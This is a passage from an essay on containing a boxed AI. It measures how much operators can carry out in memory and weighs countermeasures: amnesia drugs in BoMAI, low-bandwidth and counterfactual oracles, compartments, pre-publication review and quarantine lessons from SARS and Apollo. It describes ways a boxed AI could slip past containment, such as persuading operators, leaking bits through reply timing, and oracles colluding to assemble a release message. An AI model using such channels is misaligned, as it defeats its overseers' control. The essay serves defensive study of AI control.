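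The recording device that OpenAI found in September 2026 was a different problem because someone had brought it in. In October the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding it. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that the room had no security camera when the device was placed there, and that an unattended bag in another room contained a similar device. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data.

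Alfozan pleaded not guilty to one charge of intercepting oral communications, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites the *Wall Street Journal*. On 24 November a judge allowed his release from jail on a $1 million bond. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which relays CNBC's coverage, quotes a defence motion saying prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets.

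Whoever planted the device, it shows why the contractor rule covers what people bring in as well as what they take out. Daily Pakistan's *Saudi Engineer faces up to 5 Years in Jail* (2026) says the device included a way to transfer data discreetly. If it could transmit from the room, nobody would have had to carry a recording out, so a search at the exit might have found nothing. A search at the entrance might have found the device itself.

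### Five hundred files that bypassed the door

An earlier case at Google involved a far larger loss. In March 2024 US authorities arrested a Google software engineer and charged him with stealing trade secrets. According to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*, prosecutors alleged that he had uploaded more than 500 confidential files while secretly working for two AI companies in China. The files included what prosecutors called building blocks of the data centres where Google trained its AI models.

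Engadget's *A former Google engineer was arrested for allegedly stealing AI secrets* says the engineer uploaded files from his work laptop to personal cloud accounts from May 2022 to May 2023. Google's data-loss prevention system, software meant to detect confidential material leaving the company, allegedly missed the uploads. Prosecutors also say a colleague used the engineer's badge to make him appear to be at work when he was not, which would have made the badge records misleading. Google did not confront him about uploads until December 2023, seven months after the period in the indictment ended.

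Searching every bag at every Google building would not have found these files, because they left over the network. Exit searches are much more useful at a site with no outside connection, as an AI box is supposed to be, because the door is one of the few routes left.

Thiergart and colleagues' level-five network also has no outside connection. As a further precaution, they propose a physical limit on how fast data can leave the enclosure that holds the weights, which should keep the weights in even if other security measures fail. At a hypothetical cap of one million bits per second, sending a file of 8 trillion bits would take about 93 days. Any larger authorised transfer has to go on encrypted physical media, which someone must carry through a door where guards can check them against a record.

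### What fits in an operator's head

Once the keepers have closed the network and searched every bag, the operator's memory is the main way left to carry information out. Several researchers have tried to measure how much human memory can hold.

Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, estimated that a normal adult retains around a billion bits from a lifetime's experience. Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, explains how Landauer measured the rate at which people memorise information. He analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, and were tested minutes or days later. The tests often used true-or-false or multiple-choice questions, which could detect even a vague memory. Many experiments also tested people who had never seen the material, to measure how much could be guessed. Landauer converted the difference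 between the two groups' scores into bits and divided it by the time spent memorising. He got about two bits per second for every kind of material.

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) gives a higher figure for human behaviour in general, about 10 bits per second. One of its examples is a skilled typist who copies 120 words a minute, which is ten characters a second at five characters to a word. Each character carries only about one bit because a reader who knows English can usually guess what comes next, so the typist handles about 10 bits per second.

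At Landauer's rate of two bits per second, an operator would leave an eight-hour session with about 57,600 bits, or roughly 7 kilobytes. If a word of English carries five bits, that is about 11,500 words. The vibration-damped support in the earlier BoMAI example would leak about 40 bits in the same eight hours, so the operator could carry out more than a thousand times as much in memory.

The next table compares four things an operator might try to remember. The figures are based on a model with a trillion 8-bit weights and a forty-page text with 300 words per page.

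| Item | Size in bits | Time at 2 bits per second | Time at 10 bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One name from a list of 1,000 | 10 | 5 seconds | 1 second |
| A 128-bit encryption key | 128 | 64 seconds | 13 seconds |
| A forty-page text | 60,000 | 8 hours 20 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| A trillion 8-bit weights | 8 trillion | about 127,000 years | about 25,000 years |

The last row would change little if operators pooled what they memorised. If a thousand people each worked 250 full sessions a year, forgot nothing and never memorised the same part twice, they would carry out about 1.8 gigabytes in a year, less than 0.2 per cent of the model's 1,000 gigabytes. To steal the weights, someone has to take out a physical object or use a network, and guards and engineers can look for both. The search has to be thorough, because a memory card smaller than a postage stamp can hold the whole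 file.

### How far to trust the rates

Both rates are rough. Merkle says Landauer's estimate is probably accurate only to within a factor of ten. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) calls the 10-bit figure contested and cites a rate of about 39 bits per second for speech in 17 languages.

The two figures also measure different things. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, Zheng and Meister's rate is how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person can remove each second. For a typist, the choice of key counts, but the force of the keystroke does not. The rate measures how fast people perceive and act, not how much they remember, and a typist may remember very little of a page they have just copied.

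Zheng and Meister describe a contest in deliberate memorising, in which people study pages of binary digits for five minutes and then write them out. The record was 1,467 digits, or about 5 bits per second. Another champion memorised a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds. A pack has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, so the rate was nearly 18 bits per second. These are trained competitors working in short bursts, so their results do not show that anyone could keep up the pace for eight hours.

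An ordinary operator would do worse with random digits. A 128-bit key is 32 characters long in hexadecimal, and most people would probably need several minutes of repetition to memorize it reliably, not the 64 seconds in the table. Landauer's tests were also easier than this task. Someone who can pick the right answer from four options may be unable to write it down unprompted, and a key with one wrong character is useless.

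The errors would have to be enormous to change the result for model weights. Zheng and Meister think the evidence for photographic memory is weak, but they discuss one report of a person who seemed to memorise random dot patterns, which would require taking in about 100 bits per second. No supporting studies followed. An operator who really had that ability, and never slept, would still need about 2,500 years to memorise the trillion weights. Even at a tenth of Landauer's rate, though, an operator could memorise the key in about eleven minutes. Searches can therefore protect bulk data well, but even a perfect search can miss a short secret that an operator has memorised.

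### Keys that nobody needs to see

Encryption can reduce what a thief needs from the secure room to a short key. Suppose a laboratory keeps an encrypted backup of its model in another building. A thief who copies the backup has 8 trillion bits that are unreadable without the key. If an operator then memorizes the key, leaves the secure room and gives it to the thief, the thief has the model, even though no weights went through the door.

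Laboratories can guard well against this by making sure that no one person ever knows the key. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips to store keys in secure hardware and decrypt data only inside the chip. For the most sensitive operations, they also suggest splitting secret knowledge among several people, so that one person's memory would not be enough. A computer can use a key without displaying it, so these measures make the system only slightly less useful.

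The operator is there to read the AI's answers, so a search at the exit cannot stop the operator from leaving with them in memory. The keepers can restrict the AI to a narrow answer format, which leaves less to remember, but the operator can still remember any useful answer.

### Ideas that fit into a conversation

A valuable idea can be very small. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of the attention mechanism behind the transformer, the design underlying modern language models. Experts at their workshop said such an idea could leak through an overheard phone call or casual talk at a party. According to RAND's summary of the study, the researchers consider a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen enough to convey some ideas. They found no strong link between an idea's value and how hard it is to steal.

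The number of bits an operator must carry also depends on what the listener already knows. A full description of a training method might run to forty pages, but if a rival laboratory has already narrowed the choice to eight methods, the operator only has to remember which one works, which takes three bits (2³ = 8). Even if guards learn what the message is, they cannot judge its value from its length.

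Some controls can expose a leak after the fact. One measure at RAND's fourth level is to plant slightly different versions of a sensitive document, so that leaked text can be traced to the person or group who received that version. This works best when the leaker repeats the altered detail, which an operator who retells an idea in their own words may leave out. Tracing would also come too late if the keepers of an AI box need to stop the idea before it spreads.

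Rules about speech are meant to cover what searches miss. The US contractor rule requires companies to make sure that cleared staff know not to discuss classified information over unsecured telephones or on public transport. RAND's fifth level goes further, forbidding staff to talk about protected ideas anywhere outside approved areas, even in private conversation. Both rules depend on staff knowing what to keep secret and being willing to do so. They suit a loyal employee who knows which information is secret, but not an operator who unknowingly carries a message out for a boxed AI.

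An operator may also leave with no secret, only a changed opinion. They might have decided to vote for a larger computer, to trust a colleague they used to doubt, or to argue for fewer restrictions in the next session. Each of these is a choice between a few options, so it amounts to a bit or two of information. The operator would probably regard it as their own judgement and have nothing to declare, even if a guard asked.

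## Limiting what operators learn, remember and may say

Guards cannot search an operator's memory. To control the information in it, keepers have to erase what the operator has learned, limit what the operator learns, or restrict what the operator says afterwards.

### A random dose at the door

The version of BoMAI that Cohen and colleagues released in May 2019 included a way to erase operators' memories. After each session, the operator went into an antechamber, where a random draw decided whether they had to take a drug causing retrograde amnesia, the loss of memories formed before the dose. The probability of a dose, p, could be any value strictly between 0 and 1.

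Dosing operators at random would be an odd security measure, because the keepers would have to dose every operator to stop information from leaving in their heads. At p = 0.1, nine operators in ten would leave remembering everything. The draw was random because the mathematical proof required it.

For the proof to work, the AI had to avoid memory-cell models, which equate its reward with a number in the computer's memory. The 2019 version achieved this by penalising computing time. In Cohen and colleagues' example, a memory-cell model simulates the outside world for a year after each step before it reports the reward. Events in that year depend partly on whether the operator remembers the session, which is decided by a draw at the end of the session. The model therefore has to run each simulation on an assumed result, and redo some of it if the assumption is wrong. A model that equates the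 reward with the number the operator enters can avoid this extra computation by waiting for the draw before simulating the outside world.

A memory-cell model could avoid guessing if it assumed the operator's amnesia made no difference. But then it would not track what the operator carries out of the room, and would give the AI no reason to send anything out.

Suppose a memory-cell model guesses "drug" in a share θ of sessions. It wastes c₁ steps of computing when it wrongly guesses "no drug", and c₂ steps when it wrongly guesses "drug". Its average waste per session is

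c₁p(1 − θ) + c₂(1 − p)θ.

The model does best by always making the same guess, which wastes an average of c₁p or c₂(1 − p) steps, whichever is smaller. If either kind of mistake wastes 100 steps and p is 0.1, the model wastes at least 10 steps per session on average. If a penalty halves a model's starting weight for each extra step, 10 extra steps reduce that weight to 1/1,024 of what it would otherwise be. Giving every operator the drug would have contained the most information, but it would have broken the proof, because the model could always guess "drug" and waste nothing.

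In the comments on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Paul Christiano objected that the theorem, which guarantees safety only after some episode, did not need the amnesia drug. He argued that a model that led the AI to corrupt the memory would lose weight each time its prediction failed, so the AI would eventually stop corrupting it.

Cohen replied that he had wanted the result to follow "from reasons that don't require dangerous behavior in the interim", whereas Christiano's argument relies on the AI trying unsafe plans and failing. Christiano doubted that the drug achieved Cohen's stronger aim, because many other things resemble the memory cell and could cause the same trouble. Cohen disagreed, but in February 2020 he announced that the published version, which weights world-models differently, no longer required the antechamber.

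The 2019 paper also suggested that, for safety, operators should always have the option of taking the drug. Someone whom the AI had threatened could then make sure they did not carry out the threat themselves. This would help operators who feared giving in later, but those who had not noticed any manipulation would have no reason to ask for the drug.

### What amnesic drugs can erase

The antechamber requires a drug that erases memories of the last few hours and leaves all others intact. The best-known amnesic drugs instead cause anterograde amnesia, meaning people form few lasting memories while the drug is acting. One example is midazolam, a sedative that doctors often give before surgery. According to *Neuropsychopharmacological effects of midazolam on the human brain* (Wang, Sun and Liang, 2020), it does not harm people's ability to keep or recall what they learned before the dose.

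Trials that looked for retrograde amnesia have not found it reliably. *What is the level of evidence for the amnestic effects of sedatives*, a systematic review of research in children, covers six studies that compared midazolam with a placebo. Four found no difference in recall of events before the dose, one found less recall with midazolam, and one found more. In *Recovery of memory retention after anesthesia with remimazolam*, a trial of a related drug, patients kept their memories from before the anaesthetic whether they received remimazolam or propofol.

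In *Propofol Modulates Early Memory Consolidation in Humans* (2020), Moon, Esfahani-Bayerl and colleagues found a partial exception. They read a list of 15 words aloud five times to 96 people in four equal groups. Two groups then had eye surgery under propofol. Patients who were anesthetized about 13 minutes after learning the list later recalled a median of 10 words, compared with 13 in both control groups. Those anesthetized about 105 minutes after learning recalled 14. From the spread in these times, Moon and colleagues infer that the vulnerable period ends between 21 and 72 minutes after learning.

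For an operator leaving an eight-hour session, this would at best weaken memories from the last hour or so. Each exit would also require about an hour of general anaesthesia, with a machine to help the operator breathe. The patients who recalled fewer words could still recognise them about as well as everyone else when they heard them again. If a rival laboratory had narrowed a secret to eight methods, an operator with this memory loss might be unable to describe the right one but could still pick it out when someone read the list aloud.

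Electroconvulsive therapy, a psychiatric treatment that passes an electric current through the brain, can affect much older memories. In *An international survey of the relatives and friends of electroconvulsive therapy recipients*, 73 per cent of the 225 people who answered the question said the patient's memory of life before the treatment had worsened. Their examples included weddings and the births of children. These are relatives' impressions, not memory test results, but such losses are the opposite of the selective erasure an antechamber would need.

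The remaining option is to give midazolam before the session. An intravenous dose works for one to two hours, so a long session would need several. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that short-term memory still works under the drug, so a mildly sedated operator could probably follow a conversation from one line to the next. But mild sedation may impair more complex thinking, and brain scans of sedated people show weaker connections within networks involved in planning and problem-solving. A sedated operator would probably be easier for the AI to convince.

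The forgetting would also be patchy. Guo, Cheng and Yi (2026), in *Reassessing pharmacologic amnesia*, conclude that the amnesia from the doses doctors usually give before surgery is incomplete and unpredictable, and that the response varies appreciably between patients. They also warn that a patient can have a distressing experience during an operation and be unable to report it. Similarly, an operator who forgot the session could not tell the keepers that the AI had tried to manipulate them. To find out, someone would have to read the AI's words in the transcript without having taken the drug.

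### Opinions that outlast the memory

Even reliable amnesia might leave the AI's influence in place. Psychologists distinguish explicit memory, which a person can consciously recall, from implicit memory, which affects behaviour without conscious recall. In research that Wang and colleagues review, mild sedation with midazolam impaired explicit memory and largely spared implicit memory. Deep sedation abolished both, but a deeply sedated operator could not do the job.

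One study in their review found that people on midazolam did better at an implicit reasoning task. They learned from experience that A ranks above B and B above C, and then applied this when comparing A and C. Wang and colleagues suggest that the drug shifts learning towards a part of the brain that learns from reward. An operator on midazolam might therefore forget the AI's arguments but still learn to favour whatever the AI had encouraged.

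*Like a rolling stone*, an article on psychotherapy for people with profound amnesia, reports that they still learn the emotional value of their experiences and make decisions based on it. *The Role of Forgetting in Undermining Good Intentions* cites a classic experiment on patients with Korsakoff's amnesia as part of its evidence that people's opinions of others can be separate from their memory of the reasons. The researchers paired one face with a story of good deeds and another with a story of bad ones, then tested the patients at intervals of up to twenty days. These patients had brain damage, so they are an imperfect guide to a healthy operator on a sedative. Still, an operator who had come to trust the AI might go on trusting it after forgetting why, and would then be unable to re-examine the reasons.

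### Answers from a fixed list

Keepers can reduce how much operators need to forget by limiting what the AI can tell them. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a low-bandwidth oracle, an AI that can answer only by choosing from a list its keepers have approved. The paper assumes that the AI may be arbitrarily intelligent, that it wants to escape, and that at least one message would get it released. The design is safe as long as no such message is on the list. If the keepers want more general answers, they can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones.

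If the list has n answers, an operator learns at most log₂ n bits from each choice. With 1,000 answers, the limit is just under 10 bits. The next table shows how the total grows over 100 sessions with one answer each, and how many sessions it would take to transmit a forty-page text of 60,000 bits.

| Answers on the list | Bits per session | Bits over 100 sessions | Sessions for a forty-page text |
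|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100 | 60,000 |
| 32 | 5 | 500 | 12,000 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 997 | 6,021 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.93 | 1,993 | 3,011 |

With one session a day and a list of 1,000 answers, the forty pages would take more than 16 years. A longer list helps little, because going from a thousand answers to a million only doubles the information in each answer and gives the keepers a thousand times as many answers to check.

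The limit also assumes that the AI controls only its choice of answer. If it could also choose which second of a minute to reply in, the timing would carry almost 6 more bits (log₂ 60 ≈ 5.9). The keepers would have to show every answer after the same delay and count a refusal to answer as one of the options.

Nearly 1,000 bits over 100 sessions is a small leak compared with the 57,600 bits an operator might memorise in one unrestricted eight-hour session. The AI could still leak a 128-bit encryption key in 13 sessions. If the approved list consisted of 1,000 common English words, each harmless on its own, the AI could write a 100-word letter of its choice over 100 sessions. The keepers would have checked each word individually, but 100 words chosen from that list can form 10³⁰⁰ different sequences.

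Armstrong and O'Rourke require the oracle to care only about the reward for its next answer, so that it gains nothing by spreading a dangerous message over several answers. Using several oracles can make this kind of message possible again. In their example, the keepers trust messages of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits to answer. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before asking for the second. But if they can check only the complete answer, both oracles can gain by each supplying half of a dangerous message, because their release would bring each of them a higher reward.

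The main drawback of a low-bandwidth oracle is that people have to think of every answer in advance. Cohen and colleagues imagine asking BoMAI to write a promising agenda for cancer research. A low-bandwidth oracle could only choose from a list of agendas that researchers had already written. Its choice could still be valuable, because choosing well among 1,000 projects is hard.

Rewarding the oracle for its choice also takes time. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding both the project the oracle picks and one chosen at random, then rewarding the oracle according to how much better its pick turns out than the random one. If each comparison took a year and the keepers settled each reward before asking the next question, 100 questions would take a century.

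Forecasts give faster results. Armstrong and O'Rourke's example is to ask which company's shares will do best over the next week and give the oracle a reward of

R = (n − r) / (n − 1),

where n is the number of companies on the list and r is the chosen company's final rank. The best performer earns 1 and the worst earns 0. Here the reward depends on events outside the box, which BoMAI's sealed room is there to prevent. Investors who learned of the choice might buy the shares and make the forecast come true. An answer of 10 bits could move a great deal of money, and the oracle would have a reason to choose the company whose price it could move most. Armstrong and O'Rourke advise asking questions where knowing the oracle's answer does not change which answer is best.

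Their paper also describes the counterfactual oracle, a design that allows longer answers. On a small random share of occasions, nobody reads the answer, and an automatic system compares it with what happens and rewards the oracle for accuracy. On all other occasions, the oracle gets no reward and is switched off before anyone reads its answer, so it has no reason to try to influence its readers. It can only take questions whose answers a machine can score, and it predicts what would happen if nobody saw its prediction. In a small simulation with 26 imaginary companies, a program trained this way learned to predict profits perfectly when its forecasts stayed hidden, but kept making errors when they were public and influenced the profits.

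### Splitting the task between operators

Dividing the work into compartments also limits what each operator knows. OpenAI reportedly does this by restricting which employees may see sensitive algorithms. If the boxed AI produced a forty-page design for a water pump, four operators in separate rooms could each receive ten pages. No one operator could then walk out with the whole design, and a thief would have to recruit all four to get it.

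Each operator would also be worse at judging the design. One might approve a motor that runs hot but within its limits, while another approves a seal that works at the temperature of cold water. Only someone who saw both parts would notice that the motor will melt the seal. Armstrong and O'Rourke's warning about combining safe answers also applies here, because a fault can lie in how the parts fit together. An AI whose reward depends on the operators' marks has no reason to avoid a fault that none of them can see.

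Compartments also conflict with Cohen and colleagues' remedy for bad answers, which is to find out why a proposal failed and send a better-informed team to judge the next one. Letting the team learn more about the whole pump weakens the compartments.

Someone eventually has to put the parts of the design together. A person who does this inside the boundary learns everything the compartments were meant to divide, but if an outside engineer does it, the complete design leaves the box before anyone has examined it as a whole.

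Compartments have the fewest drawbacks when each part of the task has its own reliable test. Armstrong and O'Rourke set the same condition for splitting a question between oracles. A large calculation may divide into steps that a program can check one by one, but such a task does not need operators.

Dividing the work also exposes more people to the AI. If each operator had an independent 1 per cent chance of coming under its influence, there would be about a 3.9 per cent chance (1 − 0.99⁴) of this happening to at least one of four operators. Dividing the work may still be worthwhile if the keepers mainly fear the theft of a complete design, but it is a poor choice if the AI needs only one ally.

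### Promises and review before publication

The keepers could instead let operators learn and remember everything but require them to keep it secret. Each operator would sign an agreement not to discuss the sessions and would face dismissal or prosecution for breaking it. Operators would also have to submit any article, talk or book to a reviewer, who could remove passages or refuse permission to publish.

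These rules give anyone thinking of selling a secret a reason not to. They also help loyal but careless staff, because a reviewer may notice that a harmless-looking detail gives something away. They work best for manuscripts, which are written down and can be held for review, and less well for casual conversation, which staff don't submit for approval.

To recognise material from the box, the reviewer has to read the transcripts, which exposes them to the same messages as the operator. Lampson's rule for untrusted programs would then apply to the reviewer, who would also have to be inside the boundary. A program could compare manuscripts with transcripts without exposing anyone. It would find copied sentences easily but would be less reliable at finding ideas an operator had paraphrased.

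Secrecy rules are weakest against influence that the operator has not noticed. In the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Wei Dai worried that the AI might win high rewards by talking the operator into a world view, or by giving answers that feel extremely insightful. The operator might then want to spread these ideas, even though the AI had not planned it. Such an operator could submit an essay for review on time and answer every question honestly, and the reviewer would find no secrets and probably approve it.

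A rule that operators must label any idea that came from the AI would help only while they remember the source, which they can forget sooner than the idea. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, a study of warnings on fake news, describes the "sleeper effect", in which people at first discount a claim because they have reason to distrust it. Over time, they stop associating the claim with that reason, and the claim becomes persuasive again. An operator who was properly sceptical on leaving the room might repeat the AI's argument a year later as something they had always thought.

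Keepers could bar anyone who has talked to the AI from voting on its computing budget, permissions or release, much as a judge steps aside from a case involving a relative. This would protect those decisions without anyone having to detect the AI's influence, even if the operator sincerely believed they were impartial. However, the operator could still persuade a colleague who had a vote.

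## Holding people after exposure: what infection control shows

Keepers who cannot search or erase an operator's memory can still hold the operator for a time and watch for signs of harm. Public health services do this with people who may have caught a dangerous disease but are well. They check these people regularly for symptoms and release them if none appear.

### The risk left on the day of release

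The length of a quarantine depends on the incubation period, which is the time between catching an infection and showing symptoms. Let p be the probability that an exposure causes infection, and let F(T) be the share of infections that show by day T. The chance that someone has caught the disease but will fall ill only after release on day T is about

p(1 − F(T)).

Suppose p is 10 per cent and 95 per cent of infections cause symptoms by day T. Of 1,000 exposed people, 100 catch the disease, and 95 of them fall ill in quarantine. The other five are released along with the 900 who were never infected. The exact risk for each person released is therefore 5/905, or 0.55 per cent, compared with 0.5 per cent from the formula. Dividing the formula's result by 1 − pF(T) gives the exact figure, but this makes little difference unless p is large.

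The usual quarantine for Ebola is 21 days, because the World Health Organization puts the incubation period at 2 to 21 days. Haas (2014), in *On the Quarantine Period for Ebola Virus*, estimates that 0.2 to 12 per cent of cases appear later than that. He also points out that the curves researchers commonly fit to incubation times have no upper limit, so no quarantine is long enough to remove all the risk.

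The range is wide because the answer depends on the outbreak and the method. Several of the estimates Haas compares assume that an infected person who is still well has the same chance of falling ill each day. In that case

1 − F(T) = e^(−T/m),

where m is the mean incubation period. An analysis of Uganda's outbreak in 2000 found a mean of 3.35 days, which leaves 0.2 per cent of cases after day 21. Two analyses of the 1995 outbreak in Congo found means of 5.30 and 10.11 days, which leave 1.9 and 12.5 per cent. WHO's data from the first nine months of the West African epidemic, which began in 2013, put 5 per cent of cases after day 21.

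The probability of infection varies even more. *Control of Ebola Virus Disease*, a 2014 report from the Firestone district of Liberia, describes 74 people with high-risk exposures who agreed to quarantine in three school buildings. Twenty-one (28 per cent) developed Ebola. *Quantifying the Risk and Cost of Active Monitoring for Infectious Diseases*, which models the monitoring of exposed people in the United States, uses a probability of 1 in 1,000 for people at some or high risk and 1 in 10,000 for people at low risk. The table combines these values of p with three estimates of the share of late cases.

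| Probability of infection, p | 0.2% of cases after day 21 | 5% after day 21 | 12% after day 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | 1 in 1,800 | 1 in 71 | 1 in 30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 8,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 83,000 |

Haas thinks that a 21-day quarantine may be too short. He would extend quarantine until the burden of holding people longer equals the harm it prevents, which means longer quarantines for deadlier or more contagious diseases. *A review of epidemiological parameters from Ebola outbreaks* supports the usual 21 days, because the incubation periods observed in past outbreaks ran from 1 to 21 days, apart from one extreme outlier. Haas's highest estimate comes from the tail of a fitted curve rather than a count of patients who fell ill late, so it may well be too high. Either way, doctors can calculate the risk from hundreds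 of cases.

The formula also assumes that every infection eventually produces symptoms. Wilder-Smith, Teleman and colleagues (2005), in *Asymptomatic SARS Coronavirus Infection among Healthcare Workers, Singapore*, tested hospital staff who had been near patients with severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) and found that 7.5 per cent had caught the virus without falling ill. If a share s of infections never produces symptoms, only a test can find them, and watching people for longer cannot reduce the risk below p × s.

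### Three weeks for an unknown microbe

NASA had no data on how long a lunar germ might incubate when it planned to quarantine the first people to walk on the Moon. Most scientists doubted that anything lived there, but Carter (2001) writes in *Moon Rocks and Moon Germs* that no politician would publicly accept even a remote risk that lunar germs would kill everyone on Earth. Congress paid for a Lunar Receiving Laboratory in Houston, where the crew, their spacecraft and their rocks would stay behind a biological barrier.

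One planning committee recommended 30 days of strict quarantine. In 1969 NASA held the Apollo 11 crew for 21 days, IFLScience reports. No one had seen a lunar infection, so nobody could estimate F(21) or F(30).

Scientists who met in 1964 to discuss the danger of microbes from the Moon concluded that a quarantine was necessary but would probably fail, according to *Cosmic luck*, a DT Next news article about the historian Dagomar Degroot's research. They thought it could at best slow the microbes' release until someone developed a countermeasure. NASA, however, assured policymakers and an anxious public that its safeguards were impermeable, Degroot (2023) writes in *One Small Step for Man, One Giant Leap for Moon Microbes*, a study in the journal *Isis*.

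Officials had good reason to know otherwise. In December 1968 an inspection team listed 140 deficiencies in the laboratory, and in a rehearsal the following March every laboratory in the building had a containment failure. The rules also let doctors move an astronaut to a hospital in a medical emergency. Before the launch, critics inside the programme noticed that this would take an astronaut out of quarantine just when his symptoms suggested a lunar disease.

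The return journey also had a gap in containment. Carter writes that James Goddard, head of the federal Communicable Disease Center, warned that microbes could escape into the ocean when the capsule vented its air and the crew opened the hatch. NASA's engineers answered that hoisting a sealed capsule onto a ship would risk the crew's lives. NASA first gave way to Goddard, then changed its mind a few months before the flight. The astronauts climbed out at sea in isolation suits and later found salt water inside the suits.

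Gloves tore and pipes leaked in Houston. Time's *Space*, an article written during the quarantine, reported ten contamination alarms in less than three weeks. Most were false, but one leak exposed four technicians and brought the number of people in the crew's quarters to 23, six of whom had not expected to be there. DT Next gives a higher total of 24 exposed workers and says the failures stayed largely hidden from the public.

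The four technicians moved in around 5 August, and the crew left about five days later. Ordinary quarantine practice would restart the quarantine period for anyone who shared rooms with a newly exposed person. The Moon turned out to have no microbes, so these lapses did no harm, but the crew's good health on release in August is not evidence that the quarantine would have contained them.

### The laboratory workers who carried SARS out

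SARS infected more than 8,000 people and killed 774 before WHO declared the epidemic over in July 2003. *Laboratory Diagnosis of Four Recent Sporadic Cases of Community-acquired SARS* reports 17 confirmed cases after that date. Thirteen originated in laboratories. Six people caught the virus at work there, and seven others caught it through one of those six. The next table gives the timing of the best-documented case in each of three cities.

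| City | Likely exposure | First symptoms | Diagnosis | Days from symptoms to diagnosis | Others infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 23 August 2003 | 26 August | 9 September | 14 | 0 |
| Taipei | 6 December 2003 | 10 December | 17 December | 7 | 0 |
| Beijing | 7–22 March 2004 | 25 March | 23 April | 29 | 7 |

The Singapore patient, a 27-year-old doctoral student studying West Nile virus, did not know he had been exposed to SARS. Arab News' *Singapore Labs Investigated in Mystery SARS Case* reports that three days before he fell ill, he had visited a laboratory that also did SARS research. A review panel described in the Singapore Ministry of Health's *The Review Panel On New SARS Case And Biosafety* (2003) found that SARS virus had contaminated the West Nile samples there. China Daily's *Singapore says lab accident caused SARS case* (2003) reports that his positive test at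 first baffled the government. He had been in contact with 84 people at home, at work, in hospital and elsewhere, but none of them caught the virus.

Lieutenant Colonel Chan, an army scientist in Taipei, knew he had handled something dangerous. While cleaning his laboratory, he had found a torn waste bag leaking liquid that contained the virus. Investigators told the Associated Press that he probably thought the virus was no longer active. The day after finding the bag, he flew to a conference in Singapore, and he developed a fever when he came home on 10 December. He then shut himself in his house for six days and relied on his father for food.

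Chan's father said his son suspected SARS early but did not want to panic the public or disgrace Taiwan. Chan went to hospital only after his condition worsened and his father threatened suicide. According to the Taipei Times (2003), when he recovered, officials would not say whether they planned to discipline him for the delay. Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, add that WHO investigators found no procedure at the laboratory for reporting incidents.

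The Beijing patient was a graduate student who had worked at the National Institute of Virology for about two weeks, by the dates in the Health Alert Network's *Four Possible SARS Cases Reported in China* (2004). She did not work on SARS and never entered the high-security laboratory. *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2006) concludes that the most likely source was a batch of virus that her colleagues had treated with chemicals to kill it, then used in an ordinary laboratory without checking that the treatment had worked.

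She travelled home by train while ill and infected her mother, who died, and a nurse. Doctors treated the nurse for a lung infection and then suspected tuberculosis, and the nurse infected five more people before a blood test pointed to SARS. The authorities then quarantined 747 people in Beijing and 115 in Anhui province for 14 days, and the outbreak ended. Most of the institute's staff were also quarantined, but a few stayed at work to continue essential experiments and look after the animals, according to *SARS outbreak over, but concerns for lab safety remain* (Bulletin of the World Health Organization, 2004).

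Blood tests later showed that two other workers at the institute had probably had SARS in February. Dhawan and colleagues point out that both were in hospital at the time, so the institute may have known about them before the outbreak. The WHO statement in Infection Control Today's *Investigation into China's Recent SARS Outbreak Yields Important Lessons* (2004) called for a health service to monitor laboratory workers and for doctors to ask patients about their jobs.

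All three patients in the table fell ill within four days of leaving the laboratory where they had probably caught the virus. A 14-day quarantine would have detected all three cases, but nobody started one. Two patients did not know they had been exposed, and the third thought the leak was harmless. The keepers of an AI box know when each session takes place, so they can quarantine the operator automatically. But they would not know to quarantine someone who handled the AI's output after a check had wrongly passed it as safe, just as the Beijing student's colleagues handled virus that had wrongly passed a check.

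### A needlestick at an army laboratory

A US Army researcher who may have been exposed to Ebola in 2004 went into isolation before any symptoms could appear. Kortepeter, Martin and colleagues (2008) report in *Managing Potential Laboratory Exposure to Ebola Virus* that the researcher was injecting mice that had received the virus two days earlier when the fifth mouse kicked the syringe. The needle went through the researcher's gloves and cut the left hand. After a chemical shower to clean the protective suit, the researcher rinsed the wound with a litre of sterile water and scrubbed it for ten minutes.

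The army institute had a sealed two-bed unit for such accidents, known as "the slammer", with its own ventilation, airtight doors and a tank of disinfectant for passing out samples. The researcher entered voluntarily and stayed for 21 days while doctors took blood every day and tried to grow the virus from it. Staff wore masks and gowns from the start, without waiting for signs of illness, and had experimental drugs ready. The researcher never fell ill and never developed antibodies to Ebola.

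Unlike in the SARS cases, the researcher knew when the exposure happened, the institute treated it as serious, and isolation began before anyone could have become infectious. The outcome is weaker evidence than the procedure because there may have been no virus to catch. Later tests did not confirm that any of the five mice had virus in its blood at the time.

The unit's longer record has the same limitation. Between 1972 and 2004 the unit isolated 14 people after possible exposure to viruses that require the highest level of containment. Eight had cuts or needlesticks and six might have breathed in the virus, but none became infected. Even if each exposure had carried a 19 per cent chance of infection, all 14 people would have escaped about one time in twenty, so the record doesn't show that the risk was tiny. The schools in Liberia are better evidence that quarantine can catch cases of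 a disease, because 21 people did fall ill there.

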